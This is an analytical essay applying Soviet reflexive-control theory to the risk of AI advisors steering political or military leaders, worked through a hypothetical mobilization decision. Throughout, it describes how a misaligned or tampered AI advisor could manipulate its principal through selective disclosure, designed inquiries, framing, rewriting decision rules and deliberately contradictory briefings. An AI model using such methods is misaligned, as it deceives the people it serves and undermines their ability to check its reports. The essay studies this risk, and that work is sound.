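# Reflexive Control and the Risk of AI Advisors Steering Leaders

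## What reflexive control is and why an AI advisor fits it

Reflexive control is a Soviet and Russian military theory about getting another party to make a decision that one has chosen for them. The controller supplies information that makes the intended decision look like the sensible one, and the other party reasons their own way to it. Vladimir Lefebvre, the Soviet psychologist and mathematician who originated the theory in the 1960s, described a process in which one enemy "transmits the reasons or bases for making decisions to another" (quoted in English in Thomas (2004), *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military*). Most of the literature concerns commanders facing each other in war. But advisors also supply reasons for decisions, and some political, military and corporate leaders now take part of their advice from AI systems. If such a system served some end other than the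 leader's, it could perhaps steer the leader's decisions in the same way.

Most English-language writers use a definition from American studies of the Soviet texts. *The Soviet Theory of Reflexive Control in Historical and Psychocultural Perspective* (Chotikul, 1986), a US Naval Postgraduate School report, describes conveying "to a partner or an opponent specially prepared information" to incline the recipient "to voluntarily make the predetermined decision". Thomas uses nearly the same words. The controller first picks the decision, then works out what information would lead the target to reach it through its own reasoning. The target can be a "partner", so the two sides need not be enemies. This matters for *Russian Utilization of Reflexive Control* (Klarić and Mandić, 2024), which studies Russian influence on Serbia, a friendly state.

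"Reflexive" refers to reflection, not knee-jerk reflexes. The controller imitates the target's reasoning closely enough to know what the target would conclude from a given piece of news. *Reflexive Control* (de Goeij, 2023) uses a term from economics, describing the aim as changing the other side's perceptions of their "utility sets", roughly what they think each option is worth to them. On that reading, a controller can influence what people value as well as what they believe the facts are.

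Lefebvre also recognized a cruder, destructive kind of reflexive control, which aims only to paralyze or wreck the other side's decision-making. The constructive kind, which leads the other side to a particular decision, is most relevant to advisors.

### Lying, persuasion, coercion and perception management

Lying is a large part of reflexive control, and Lefebvre remarked that in a conflict, unlike a scholarly debate, "the most inventive liar wins". But the aim is to lead the target to a particular decision, and any information that does so will serve, whether true or false. Chotikul argued that the material needs some grounding in reality, or the target will become suspicious. Thomas (2019), in *Russia’s Reflexive Control Theory*, quotes a Russian military writer of 2006 who had false information mainly in mind but allowed for "partly true information" under certain conditions. Clifford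 Reid, an American who went through the Soviet sources in the 1980s, put giving the opponent an erroneous *or incomplete* picture first on his list of methods, and an incomplete picture need not contain a single false sentence. Klarić and Mandić do list a false picture of reality among the marks of the method, but the standard definition requires only "specially prepared" information, which can be true.

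In open persuasion, unlike reflexive control, the target knows what the persuader wants. When a defense minister argues in cabinet for mobilization, colleagues can see the minister's goal and discount the argument. If the minister instead quietly chooses which intelligence reports reach the cabinet, so that mobilization looks like the only reasonable course, that comes close to reflexive control. The controller hides which decision they want and, preferably, that anyone is influencing the target.

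The line between reflexive control and coercion is less clear. Lefebvre wrote that control of an opponent's decision comes "not by blatant force" but from giving the opponent grounds from which to derive the decision logically. Yet Major General M. D. Ionov, one of the first Soviet officers to take up the theory, began his list of methods with "power pressure", which included ultimatums, threats of sanctions and demonstrations of force. The two views can be reconciled if a show of force is treated as evidence. Tanks on a border may lead a rival to conclude, by its own reasoning, that the attack will come there, whereas a rival that simply gives in to an explicit demand has merely been coerced. This difficulty hardly arises with an AI advisor, which has no military force to display.

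The nearest American idea is perception management. Thomas thinks the two are similar, except that reflexive control tries more to control its subject than to manage it. Perhaps the difference is that reflexive control aims for a certain decision, and perception management only for a certain belief. The labels are an unreliable guide to this difference, though. The Russian word *upravlenie* can mean either "control" or "management", and Keir Giles, a researcher whom Kamphuis (2018) cites, observed that Russian sources have partly replaced the older phrase with "perception management", apparently taking it from Western writing. According to Klarić and Mandić, "reflexive control" is now far more common in Western texts about Russia than in Russian primary sources.

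### History

Reflexive control theory grew out of cybernetics, the study of control in complex systems. The Soviet Union first rejected cybernetics as a reactionary pseudoscience but had accepted it by 1956. In the early 1960s, a computing center at the Ministry of Defense was looking for ways to optimize decisions, and most of the scientists there who worked on this used game theory. Lefebvre was in a sub-unit that developed algorithms. According to Chotikul, in 1963 he proposed a modeling system with one unit to simulate one's own decisions, another to simulate the adversary's, and a third to make the choice.

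Critics objected that a sound decision should guarantee its result whatever the adversary does, so there is no need to guess the adversary's decisions. Lefebvre replied with the idea of reflexive control. The adversary decides using information about the ground, the troops on both sides and their ability to fight. Some of that information comes from us, so we can shape it until the choice that looks optimal to the adversary is the one that suits us. Lefebvre thus treated the opponent's calculation, which game theory took as given, as something we can influence.

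In 1968 a KGB agent named Panov wrote a classified report on this work, and by Lefebvre's account the authorities classified the whole subject soon afterward. Chotikul took this as evidence that the Soviet leadership thought the theory extremely valuable. That reading may deserve little weight, because the story comes from Lefebvre, who had by then moved to the United States and was urging Americans to take the theory seriously. The secrecy also didn't last long. K. V. Tarakanov discussed the idea in a 1974 book on mathematics and armed conflict, and in 1976 two senior officers, V. V. Druzhinin and D. S. Kontorov, featured it prominently in *Problems of Military Systems Engineering*. They claimed it was already widely used in teaching, politics, diplomacy and administration, and valued it for training and controlling one's own troops as well as for controlling the enemy.

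A second group of military writers took up reflexive control in the 1990s. Ionov had been writing about "control of the enemy" since the 1970s, but he didn't call it reflexive control because no Soviet military encyclopedia contained the term. Colonel S. Leonenko, Colonel S. A. Komov and the naval officer F. Chausov followed with definitions and lists of techniques. Yüksel (2023), in *The continuity and discontinuity of fundamental military concepts in Russian military thought*, counts reflexive control among five fundamental concepts from 1990 to 2010 and connects it with a wider Russian debate about non-military means of war, especially information.

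The wording changed very little over this time. Tarakanov wrote in 1974 of giving the enemy reasons from which he can "logically infer his own decision". In a Russian collection of military terms published in 2018, the controller transmits a "justification" for a decision. This is good evidence that the doctrine has been stable, but how often it has worked is much less settled.

### The filter

Leonenko wrote in 1995 that a "filter" stands between the controller's information and the enemy commander's decision. No commander can give equal weight to every report, so each relies on a fairly stable set of concepts, knowledge, ideas and experience to separate the useful from the useless and the true from the false. In his account, the chief task of reflexive control is to find the weak link in this filter and exploit it.

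Komov's technique of "pacification" leads the enemy to believe that troops preparing to attack are only carrying out routine training. The weak link it exploits can be a reasonable habit. Suppose a general staff has watched its neighbor hold maneuvers every September for ten years. It has been right to treat the troop movements as training each time, so it reasonably expects the same this year. If the neighbor prepares an attack in September, it may hardly need to forge anything, because the staff's own experience will lead it to mistake the preparations for training.

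Thomas notes that the principle applies to computer-based decision-makers as well as human ones, and that in the information age the filter consists of both human and machine data processors. Leonenko thought that a computer's speed and accuracy could help its owner see through a deception, but that its lack of human intuition could lead it to accept something an experienced officer would find odd.

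Thomas also suggested that there might be two layers to control. The first consists of sensors, satellites and radars, and the second of the human minds that turn their output into knowledge and decisions. An AI system that reads several hundred reports overnight, discards most of them and writes two pages for a head of government does much of the work that Thomas, in 2004, reasonably assigned to human minds.

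### Outside the filter and inside it

An AI advisor is part of the filter that an enemy has to get information through to influence a leader. Almost everything that makes an AI advisor relevant to reflexive control follows from this position.

An outside enemy must first learn how the leader thinks, including what Thomas lists as prejudices, likes and dislikes. The enemy must then place material where the leader's intelligence service will find it, and make it plausible enough to get past people whose job is to distrust it. After that, the enemy may only be able to wait. According to Chotikul, Soviet researchers concluded that reflexive control can work without feedback, but that feedback helps the controller measure the effect and correct mistakes.

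Most of these obstacles are low or absent for an advisor. The leader's questions reveal their worries, and their decisions after a briefing give the advisor feedback on it. The advisor can reach the leader every morning. Ionov held that success is more likely when the controller knows the enemy's original plan, and an advisor may well have helped draft the leader's. An advisor with the wrong aims is also already a weak link, so the controller doesn't have to find one.

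Being well placed to steer a leader does not guarantee that an AI advisor would succeed. Chiefs of staff and heads of intelligence have always filtered what leaders see, and leaders have coped, in part by listening to several advisors and remembering what each stands to gain. A leader can also cross-examine an advisor, unlike a decoy tank, and can keep the briefings and compare them later with what happened. AI may concentrate the work of advising, because a single system can gather, summarize, rank and recommend for the leader, the ministers and the staff who are supposed to check one another. The Soviet and Russian writers did not have AI advisors in mind, so predictions drawn from their theory still need to be tested.

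The *principal* is the decision-maker an advisor serves. An *AI advisor* is an AI system that gathers, summarizes or ranks information for the principal, or recommends what to do. *Steering* means moving the principal's choice toward a goal the principal has not agreed to, by shaping what they know or how they weigh it. Ordinary advice also moves choices, but toward goals the principal shares.

Steering can have two different origins. A *misaligned advisor* has goals or trained habits that differ from what the principal wants. These differences may be slight. A system that learned in training that people give high marks to reassuring answers may lean toward reassurance without pursuing any goal. This is steering, but not reflexive control in the strict sense, because nobody picked the decision in advance. A *misused advisor* is one that someone other than the principal uses for their own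 ends, such as a foreign intelligence service, a faction in the leader's own office or an employee of the company that built the system. This human controller is much like the one Lefebvre described, and acts through the advisor's place inside the filter.

### The mobilization case

Suppose a country begins a large military exercise near its neighbor's border, and the neighbor's leader has to decide whether to mobilize. The exercise may be genuine, or it may be cover for an attack, as in Komov's "pacification". Mobilizing is expensive, takes reservists away from their jobs and could frighten the other country into starting the war it is meant to prevent. But if the leader does nothing and an attack comes, the army will be unprepared. An AI advisor reads the satellite reports, intercepted messages and diplomatic cables, and briefs the leader each morning.

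The leader at first thinks there is a 30% chance that the exercise is cover for an attack, and will mobilize if that estimate reaches 50%. The 30% estimate is part of the leader's *image of the situation*, meaning what the leader believes the facts to be. The 50% threshold is part of the *decision rule*, which the Soviet texts call "doctrine", the procedure that turns a goal and an image of the situation into a choice. A 50% threshold suits a leader who thinks a needless mobilization is as bad as an attack on an unprepared country. A leader who feared the attack more would set a lower threshold.

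If the neighbor's intelligence service controls the advisor, it will want to keep the leader's estimate of the chance of an attack below 50%, even when the evidence of an attack is strong. Other advisors might try to raise the estimate, such as a misaligned system that was penalized heavily in training for missed attacks and hardly at all for false alarms. The leader's starting estimate of 30% means odds of 3 to 7, and the leader mobilizes once the odds are even. So to get the leader to mobilize, the briefings have to contain evidence that seems to the leader about 2.3 times as likely if an attack is coming as if the neighbor is only holding exercises.

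## How the theory models a decision and its control

In the mobilization case, the leader estimates a 30% chance of attack, which is below the 50% threshold, and for now does nothing. Lefebvre modeled decisions in much the same way. A decision-maker has an image of the situation, a goal and a decision rule, and the decision follows from them much as the result of a calculation follows from its inputs. A controller who wants a different decision can change any of the three.

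A short formula captures the leader's choice. Let p be the leader's estimate of the chance of an attack, M the harm of a needless mobilization and A the harm of an attack on an unprepared country. If the leader cares only about avoiding these two mistakes, mobilizing risks an average loss of (1 − p) × M, and waiting risks p × A. The leader should mobilize when

p / (1 − p) ≥ M / A

The left side is the odds of an attack, which come from the leader's image of the situation. The right side compares the two mistakes and depends on the leader's goals. The decision rule is to compare the two sides. The leader's 50% threshold corresponds to M / A = 1.

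Suppose the evidence of an attack has grown, and an honest briefing would now raise the leader's estimate of its probability to 60%, or odds of 3 to 2. The neighbor's intelligence service controls the advisor and wants to prevent mobilization. It could do this by keeping the leader's estimate below 50%, or by leaving the estimate at 60% and making a needless mobilization seem more than one and a half times as bad as an attack on an unprepared country.

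According to Chotikul, the Soviet theorists thought reflexive control could succeed whatever the quality of the opponent's reasoning, as long as the controller imitated it accurately. If the controller knows that a leader overreacts to satellite photographs, that leader is as controllable as one who weighs them correctly. But Druzhinin and Kontorov thought the controller needed "profound knowledge" of the enemy's politics, ideology, doctrine, objectives, forces, organization and psychology, and even of the commanders' personal qualities, relations with one another and emotional state.

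### Images and images of images

Lefebvre's notation keeps track of who believes what. T is the real situation, Tx is side X's image of it, and Ty is side Y's image. Each further letter adds an observer. Txy is X's image as Y imagines it, and Tyx is Y's image as X imagines it, so it helps to read the letters from the right: Tyx means "X thinks that Y thinks". The general form that Chotikul gives is a polynomial:

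Ω = T + Qx + Py

Here Ω is the whole interaction, Q is everything X is aware of, and P is everything Y is aware of. Suppose X sees only the situation, so that Q = T. Y sees the situation and also has some idea of what X sees, so P = T + Tx. Multiplying out gives

Ω = T + Tx + (T + Tx)y = T + Tx + Ty + Txy

The polynomial lists the images that exist, joined by plus signs. Its coefficients are Boolean, so each image is either present or absent. The polynomial can therefore show that the leader has an image of the situation, but not that the leader puts the chance of an attack at 30%. It records who holds which image, and is most useful for working out whose belief a message would change.

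In the mobilization case, let X be the neighbor, acting through its intelligence service, and Y the leader. T is whether an attack is really coming, and Ty includes the leader's estimate of this. Txy is what the leader thinks the neighbor believes, for example about how well the leader's army could defend the border. Tyx is what the service thinks the leader believes, and the operation works only if the service gets this right. Novikov and Chkhartishvili (2014), in *Mathematical Models of Informational and Strategic Reflexion*, consider some mismatch between reality and people's image of it inevitable, so the service may only have to enlarge a mistake the leader is already making.

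Later Russian work restates these ideas in game-theoretic terms. *Reflexion in mathematical models of decision-making* (Novikov, Korepanov and Chkhartishvili, 2018) gives each agent an "awareness structure", a tree of beliefs about the situation, about other agents' beliefs, and so on. Its notation puts the letters in the opposite order from Lefebvre's, starting with the agent who is doing the thinking. The paper uses the term "phantom agent" for an opponent who exists only in someone's mind but still affects what that person does.

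In the theory's solution to such a game, an "informational equilibrium", every agent, real or phantom, chooses the action that is best given its own beliefs. Agents with identical beliefs choose identical actions, and the tree must involve only finitely many different agents. The leader therefore responds to a phantom neighbor rather than the real one. If this phantom is cautious and thinks the border is well defended, the leader's best choice is to stay calm, whatever the real neighbor is planning. An advisor who describes the neighbor's thinking every morning has a large part in creating the phantom.

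### The basic operations

Lefebvre wrote the simplest kind of control as Tyx → Ty. X has in mind an image for Y to hold, and the operation succeeds when Y actually holds it. The same pattern works for the other elements of a decision. With G for a goal, D for a decision rule and R for a finished decision, Chotikul's list of operations begins with these four:

| Operation | Notation | What the advisor does in the mobilization case |
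|---|---|---|
| Transferring a false situation | Tyx → Ty | Reports that the units at the border carry only training ammunition |
| Creating a goal | Gyx → Gy | Persuades the leader that keeping the economy calm matters most this month |
| Creating a decision rule | Dyx → Dy | Proposes that the country should mobilize only after two foreign governments confirm the threat |
| Transferring a decision | Ryx → Ry | Recommends putting two brigades on alert instead, and the leader agrees |

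The operations can also form chains. In Tyx → Ty → Gy, the controller supplies an image and lets the target derive a goal from it. For instance, if the briefings describe the neighbor's president as weak and looking for a way out, the leader may decide to offer talks without anyone suggesting it.

Chotikul thought that the target's goals and image of the situation were the easiest elements to influence, and that the rest of the decision process was probably harder to reach. This makes sense for an outside enemy, who can move tanks where a satellite will photograph them but can't easily rewrite a general staff's procedures. It may not hold for an AI advisor, because a leader who asks one to draft the criteria for mobilization gives it direct access to the decision rule.

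Transferring a decision is harder still for an outsider, since few leaders knowingly take suggestions from an enemy, but recommending decisions is part of an advisor's job. Even so, transferring a decision doesn't fit the standard definition of reflexive control very well, because the target must reach the decision through their own reasoning. A leader who signs a recommendation without thinking about it hasn't done that. Steering by recommendation could therefore work and still be simpler than what Lefebvre had in mind.

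### Reid's ten mechanisms

The best-known list in English is Clifford Reid's, which Thomas reproduces. The table below condenses it and applies each mechanism to the mobilization case. In the first seven rows, the neighbor's service controls the advisor and wants to prevent mobilization.

| Reid's mechanism | What the controller changes | Mobilization case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transfer an image of the situation | Ty | The briefing leaves out the field hospitals near the border |
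| 2. Create a goal for the opponent | Gy | A threat on another border forces the leader to deal with that first |
| 3. Form a goal by transferring an image of the situation | Ty, and through it Gy | The neighbor looks short of fuel, so the leader decides to press for a treaty |
| 4. Transfer an image of one's own perception | Txy | The leader thinks the neighbor considers the border too well defended to attack |
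| 5. Transfer an image of one's own goal | Gxy | The leader thinks the neighbor's government only wants to impress its voters |
| 6. Transfer an image of one's own decision rule | Dxy | The leader thinks the neighbor never attacks without calling up reservists first |
| 7. Transfer one's own perception so that the opponent deduces a goal | Txy, and through it Gy | The neighbor's generals seem to fear a first strike, so the leader tries above all not to alarm them |
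| 8. Control a two-sided conflict as a third party | Images on one or both sides | A third country controls the advisor and makes the exercise look like an attack, hoping to start a war |
| 9. Control an opponent who is using reflexive control | The opponent's belief that their own deception is working | The leader's army feigns weakness as a trap, and the advisor reports that the neighbor believes it, so the leader keeps up the act by not mobilizing |
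| 10. Control an opponent whose decision rule is game theory | The numbers the opponent calculates with | The leader's staff work out the best option from a table of outcomes that the advisor filled in |

Thomas says the first seven are essentially principles of deception. Reid's example of the fifth is a basketball player's feint. The sixth can be done in public. Thomas cites a Russian major general, A. F. Klimenko, who wrote in 1997 that the country's military doctrine reflexively controls the other side. Adversaries read the doctrine to learn how Russia makes decisions, so Russia can write it with them in mind.

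The fifth mechanism has a different meaning if the advisor is misaligned and has no outside controller. X is then the advisor itself, and Gxy is the leader's idea of the advisor's goals. A leader who thinks the advisor shares their goals has little reason to question which facts it presents. A misaligned advisor might not have to do anything to create this impression, because most people would assume this about a system they had bought to help them.

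The eighth mechanism could be more practical with AI than it was in Reid's time. If both governments took advice from the same company's system, anyone who gained control of it could shape each side's image of the other. The ninth is a warning to leaders who enjoy outwitting people, because someone running a deception is eager to hear that it is working, and the other side can exploit this.

Reid and Chotikul each list ten entries, but the entries differ. Chotikul includes the direct transfer of a decision rule or a decision, as well as "neutralization of an opponent's deductions". Reid has no separate entries for these but includes the third party and the game theorist. Druzhinin and Kontorov list four main types: camouflage, disinformation, demonstrations of readiness to act, and "stimulation", which covers almost any information that causes the adversary to act as planned. The lists are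 probably best read as different ways of classifying the same range of methods, so the number ten has little importance.

### Messages, processing and paralysis

The controller can choose the messages that reach the target, which Chotikul calls informational control, or change how the target processes them, which she calls cognitive control. Informational control sends material through Leonenko's filter as it stands, while cognitive control alters the filter.

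An advisor that withholds one satellite report is using informational control. If it instead spends a year teaching the leader that satellite reports are usually wrong, it is using cognitive control, which could have much wider effects. The leader would then discount even a genuine report that arrived by another route, and might keep doing so after replacing the advisor.

In the mobilization case, destructive control would serve the neighbor almost as well as constructive control, even though it only disrupts the target's ability to decide. If the leader can't decide, the country doesn't mobilize, so the advisor could succeed just by producing contradictory assessments until the attack begins. This works only because the neighbor benefits from inaction. An advisor biased toward mobilizing would have to bring the leader to a definite decision, which is presumably harder.

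### Rank of reflection

A side's *rank of reflection*, or degree of reflex, is the number of layers of images it takes into account. In Leonenko's scheme, as Thomas explains it, a side that acts without regard to its opponent's behavior has degree 0. A side has degree 1 if it models its opponent but assumes the opponent isn't modeling it in return. It has degree 2 if it recognizes that its opponent is at degree 1 and allows for this.

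Suppose an advisor exaggerates the danger of attack, and a leader mobilizes when the estimated probability of attack reaches 50%. A leader at degree 0 accepts the advisor's figures. A leader at degree 1 has noticed the exaggeration and subtracts 10 percentage points from every figure. If the advisor has learned about this correction, it can operate at degree 2. When the evidence supports an estimate of 45%, the advisor reports 62%, the leader corrects this to 52%, and the country mobilizes.

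The usual argument for the higher rank is that the side one step ahead can work out its opponent's move and prepare for it, while the opponent can't do the same. Thomas says the side with the highest degree of reflex is most likely to win. That degree depends mainly on the side's analytical ability, general learning and experience, and knowledge of the enemy. A capable AI advisor with a record of several hundred conversations with the leader could do well on all of these.

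But a higher rank helps only if it is the right one for the opponent. Suppose the leader replaces the exaggerating advisor with an honest one and keeps subtracting 10 points. The new advisor correctly reports 55%, the leader reads this as 45%, and the country fails to mobilize when it should have. The leader would have done better at degree 0.

Behavioral game theory has the same problem in its "level-k" models, which date from the mid-1990s. A rank 0 player acts at random, a rank 1 player makes the best response to random play, and a rank 2 player makes the best response to rank 1. Novikov and colleagues point out that the players' actions are generally not the best responses to what their opponents actually do. Each player responds to an assumption about the others, which may be wrong.

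In the related "cognitive hierarchy" model, a player expects a mixture of all the lower ranks, in their true proportions. If 20% of people have rank 0 and 40% have rank 1, a player of rank 2 expects one opponent in three to have rank 0 and two in three to have rank 1. The player therefore hedges between the possibilities, which is often wiser than betting on one. Modelers also don't usually need many ranks to describe real people, and in the level-k model they generally assume that nobody goes above rank 2. So the Soviet claim should probably be weakened to say that the advantage goes to the side that judges its opponent's rank correctly, and that being able to reach a higher rank makes this easier.

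Lefebvre also applied rank to whole countries. He told Chotikul that he believed American society had a rank of 0, because Americans considered only their own view of the situation, while Soviet society had a rank of 1 that was rising quickly. Chotikul offers no measurement of this, and it is hard to see how one could be made. Rank describes how a person reasons about a particular opponent, so the same official might have rank 2 in arms talks and rank 0 when reading a summary from a computer.

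### How much the model can predict

Lefebvre's basic model describes a conflict but gives little help in calculating what anyone will do. Shemayev, who works in the field, argues in *Cognitive Approach to Modeling Reflexive Control in Socio-Economic Systems* (2007) that the models are descriptive, which makes it difficult to get practical results from them, and that they leave out how a situation develops over time. However, Shemayev mentions other equations by Lefebvre that take a person's self-image into account and give the probability of a specific action.

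Shemayev's remedy is to represent each side's beliefs as a "fuzzy cognitive map", a network of factors that strengthen or weaken one another. In the mobilization case, field hospitals at the border might strongly raise the expectation of an attack, and a new trade agreement might slightly lower it. An analyst can run the map forward to predict how a change in one factor spreads to the others, or backward from a desired result to find which factors to change. The second use is the one that addresses the controller's problem. The article illustrates the method with sample diagrams but doesn't test it on real decision-makers.

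The controller's problem also has a standard form in the mathematics of organizations. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) describes a controller who chooses among possible controls, which can include incentives, constraints and information. Each control leaves the target with one or more best actions, and the controller looks for the control with the most valuable outcome. If several actions are equally good for the target, an optimistic controller assumes the target will pick the one the controller prefers, and a cautious controller assumes the target will pick the one the controller likes least. A leader with an estimate of exactly 50% has no reason to prefer either choice, so a cautious controller would want to keep the estimate clearly below 50%.

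However, real people don't switch cleanly from one choice to another at a threshold. Novikov and colleagues describe a "quantal best response", in which people make mistakes more often when those mistakes reduce their payoff less. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(λu), where u is its expected payoff and λ measures how sensitive the person is to differences in payoff. Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 5 and each of the leader's two possible mistakes lowers the payoff by 1. A leader whose estimate is 60% then mobilizes 73% of the time, and one whose estimate is 40% mobilizes 27% of the time.

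If the neighbor's service lowered the leader's estimate from 60% to 40%, it would have succeeded completely in transferring a false image, but the leader would still mobilize more than a quarter of the time. Likewise, a leader who does what the controller wanted might have done it anyway. Since a single striking case shows very little, measuring steering requires comparing many decisions made with and without the influence.

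### Control without feedback

A thermostat uses feedback: it measures the room's temperature and adjusts the heating. A heater on a timer has no feedback, so it keeps the room comfortable only if the person who set the timer predicted the weather correctly. Chotikul reports that Soviet researchers believed all control needed feedback until their experiments showed that reflexive control could work without it. She writes that the controller can omit feedback "without adverse results" where it would be hard to arrange or too expensive.

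The support for this is very thin. Chotikul doesn't identify the experiments or say who took part, what they had to decide or how often the control succeeded. She reviewed open literature and supplemented it with interviews with two Soviet émigrés. A reader can't give much weight to results that nobody has described, though careful experiments may have taken place and remained secret.

The model makes the claim plausible in principle. A controller who knows the target's image, goal and decision rule exactly can calculate the decision in advance and doesn't need to watch the target. But without feedback, small errors go uncorrected. Suppose the neighbor's service believes the leader will mobilize at 50%, and has the advisor hold the estimate at 45%. If the leader's real threshold is 40%, the country mobilizes and the operation fails. An advisor with feedback might have noticed the leader asking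 how long a call-up would take, and lowered the estimate further.

An AI advisor in daily use gets plenty of feedback, so for most kinds of steering it doesn't matter much whether the Soviet claim is true. The claim matters more when someone tampers with a system before a government adopts it and then loses access to it. That person can't correct mistakes, and has to rely on having predicted the leader well or on the system's ability to adapt.

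## Steering with true information through selection, options and wording

An advisor who makes only true statements can still steer a decision by choosing what to look into, which results to report (*selective disclosure*), which options to list and how to word them (*framing*). This is harder to catch than lying, which anyone can expose by checking the facts. Economists have worked out how far the choice of inquiry can shift a decision, and psychologists have measured the effects of wording for more than forty years.

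### Designing the inquiry

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) asks whether a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate before a judge who reasons perfectly and knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing. The prosecutor can't lie or hide results, and can only choose what to investigate, such as whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order. The judge initially puts the chance of guilt at 30% and convicts if it reaches 50%. The mobilization case uses the same numbers, so the result carries over directly.

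Suppose the advisor wants the leader to mobilize. With no briefing, the leader never does. If the advisor finds out everything and reports it, the leader mobilizes exactly when an attack is coming, which is 30% of the time. The advisor can get the leader to mobilize more often by choosing an inquiry that always leads to an alarm when an attack is coming and also leads to one 3 times in 7 when it isn't. For example, the advisor could truthfully report whenever fuel convoys move up to the border, if they do so before every attack and during three exercises in seven.

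Out of 100 such situations, an attack is coming in 30, and the alarm sounds in all of them. The other 70 are exercises, and the alarm sounds in 30 of those. When it sounds, the leader correctly concludes that the chance of attack is 30 in 60, or 50%, and mobilizes. In the remaining 40 there is no alarm, and the leader knows for certain that it is an exercise. The leader therefore mobilizes 60% of the time, despite knowing that only 30% of these situations are attacks.

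If the leader reasons correctly, the only limit on the advisor is that the leader's estimates after the briefing must average out to the estimate before it. Here 60% × 0.5 + 40% × 0 = 30%. If the leader starts at p and mobilizes at a higher threshold t, the highest mobilization rate that any inquiry can produce is p / t. A leader who starts at 10% and mobilizes at 50% will therefore mobilize at most 20% of the time, and one who starts at 30% and mobilizes at 80% will do so at most 37.5% of the time. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other way of communicating, even one that lets the advisor lie, can produce a higher rate if the leader understands the arrangement.

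These briefings leave the leader neither better nor worse off. Without them, the leader never mobilizes and is wrong in the 30 attacks, and with them, the leader mobilizes needlessly 30 times, which this leader considers equally bad. The briefings can't make the leader worse off because someone who knows how the alarm works can always ignore it. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that if persuasion systematically harms people in the real world, limited rationality may be the cause.

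The neighbor's intelligence service can also use this method to prevent mobilization. Suppose the leader already puts the chance of attack at 60% and would mobilize if no further news came. The service has the advisor look for a reassuring sign, such as families visiting the camps, that is always present during an exercise and present just under two-thirds of the time before an attack. In 100 such situations, the leader hears the reassuring news in all 40 exercises and in almost 40 of the 60 attacks. The news lowers the leader's estimate to slightly below 50%. The country therefore mobilizes only in the remaining 20 or so situations and is unprepared for almost 40 attacks.

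All this depends on the decision being yes or no. If the leader could call up reservists in proportion to the chance of attack, the average call-up would be 30% whatever the advisor chose to investigate. An advisor therefore has more to gain from choosing what to investigate when the leader has only a few options and a sharp threshold between them.

The scheme is also fragile because the alarm is only just convincing. A leader whose real threshold is 60% would never respond to it. Robertson extended the courtroom example to a judge who especially dreads convicting the innocent, and found that the result depends on the prosecutor knowing exactly how strong this dread is. An advisor who is unsure of the threshold needs a margin, but designing the alarm to produce an estimate of 60% lowers the mobilization rate from 60% to 50%. A leader who is undecided at exactly 50% also benefits from even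 a little outside information, so one call to a military attaché who has visited the camps could undo the advisor's work.

### When the leader doesn't know the design

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the advisor decides in advance how to investigate and reports whatever it finds, and that the leader knows the design of the investigation. They think this is reasonable where, for example, a drug company has to register a trial before enrolling patients. An AI advisor could come close to meeting these conditions by following a fixed warning rule that the leader's staff could read. But a leader who receives a two-page briefing every morning usually has little idea how the advisor chose the facts in it.

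Suppose the advisor can check ten warning signs, such as canceled leave or new field kitchens. Each sign is independently present 60% of the time before an attack and 40% of the time during an exercise. The advisor finds three that are present and reports only those three. A leader who treats them as a fair sample multiplies the odds of attack by 1.5 for each one. This raises the estimated probability of attack from 30% to 59%, so the country mobilizes.

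A leader who knows that the advisor went looking for three signs will raise the estimate only to 34% on the same true facts. At least three of the ten signs are present before 99% of attacks, but also during 83% of exercises, so finding three means very little. A fact-checker would confirm all three signs whether or not the leader knew how they were chosen.

The 60% ceiling doesn't hold for an unsuspecting leader. The advisor can find three signs in 88% of all situations, and the leader mobilizes in each of them. The well-known courtroom result is therefore in a way the milder case, because an advisor gains much more from a leader who doesn't think about how the advisor selects facts.

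Many real leaders would fall in between, suspecting that something is wrong with the advisor without being sure. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models this with a central bank that usually issues an honest official report but sometimes publishes whatever the country's leader wants. Firms reading the report can't tell which has happened. In the mobilization case, suppose the advisor may have been tampered with so that it sounds the alarm every day. If the leader puts the chance of this above 3 in 7, even an otherwise perfect alarm can't raise the leader's estimate from 30% to 50%, and the leader should ignore it. Below 3 in 7, the alarm's designer can make up for the suspicion by having the honest version give fewer false alarms, and can still get mobilization 60% of the time.

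### How a wary listener limits a biased advisor

Economists call it *cheap talk* when an expert has not committed to any rule and can say anything without penalty. If such an advisor always wants mobilization, it will raise the alarm every day. The alarm then carries no information, so the leader disregards it and the country never mobilizes. This result differs from the 60% in the courtroom model only because this advisor cannot commit to a rule.

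An advisor who disagrees less with the leader can still convey some information. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a biased expert facing a wary listener reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Suppose the right number of brigades to send to the border is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the advisor always wants 10 more than that. The advisor can't credibly give an exact figure, because the leader would subtract 10, and the advisor would then have a reason to add 10 more.

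But the advisor can credibly report whether the right number is above or below 30. On hearing "below", a leader who wants to avoid large errors sends 15 brigades, the middle of that range, and on hearing "above" sends 65. When the right number is exactly 30, the advisor would like 40 brigades, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it gains nothing by misreporting in either direction. With a bias of this size, no finer division is credible. If the advisor wanted 25 extra brigades, even the two-way report would not be credible. A wary leader is protected from exaggeration but loses most of the detail the advisor has.

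*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one extreme of the field and, at the other, models in which an expert can withhold information but can't lie. A wary listener can also guard against withholding, by treating silence as bad news for the expert's case. If the leader knows that a satellite passed over the border on Tuesday, and an advisor who favors mobilization doesn't mention it, the pictures probably showed nothing alarming. But to reason this way, the leader has to know about the satellite pass and which way the advisor leans. A leader who relies on an AI system to read the reports may know neither.

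### Framing

Selection changes the leader's estimate of the chance of attack. Framing can leave the estimate alone and change how the leader weighs the outcomes.

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people if nothing were done. One group of 152 chose between a program that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% took the certain option. Another group of 155 chose between the same programs described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group took the certain option.

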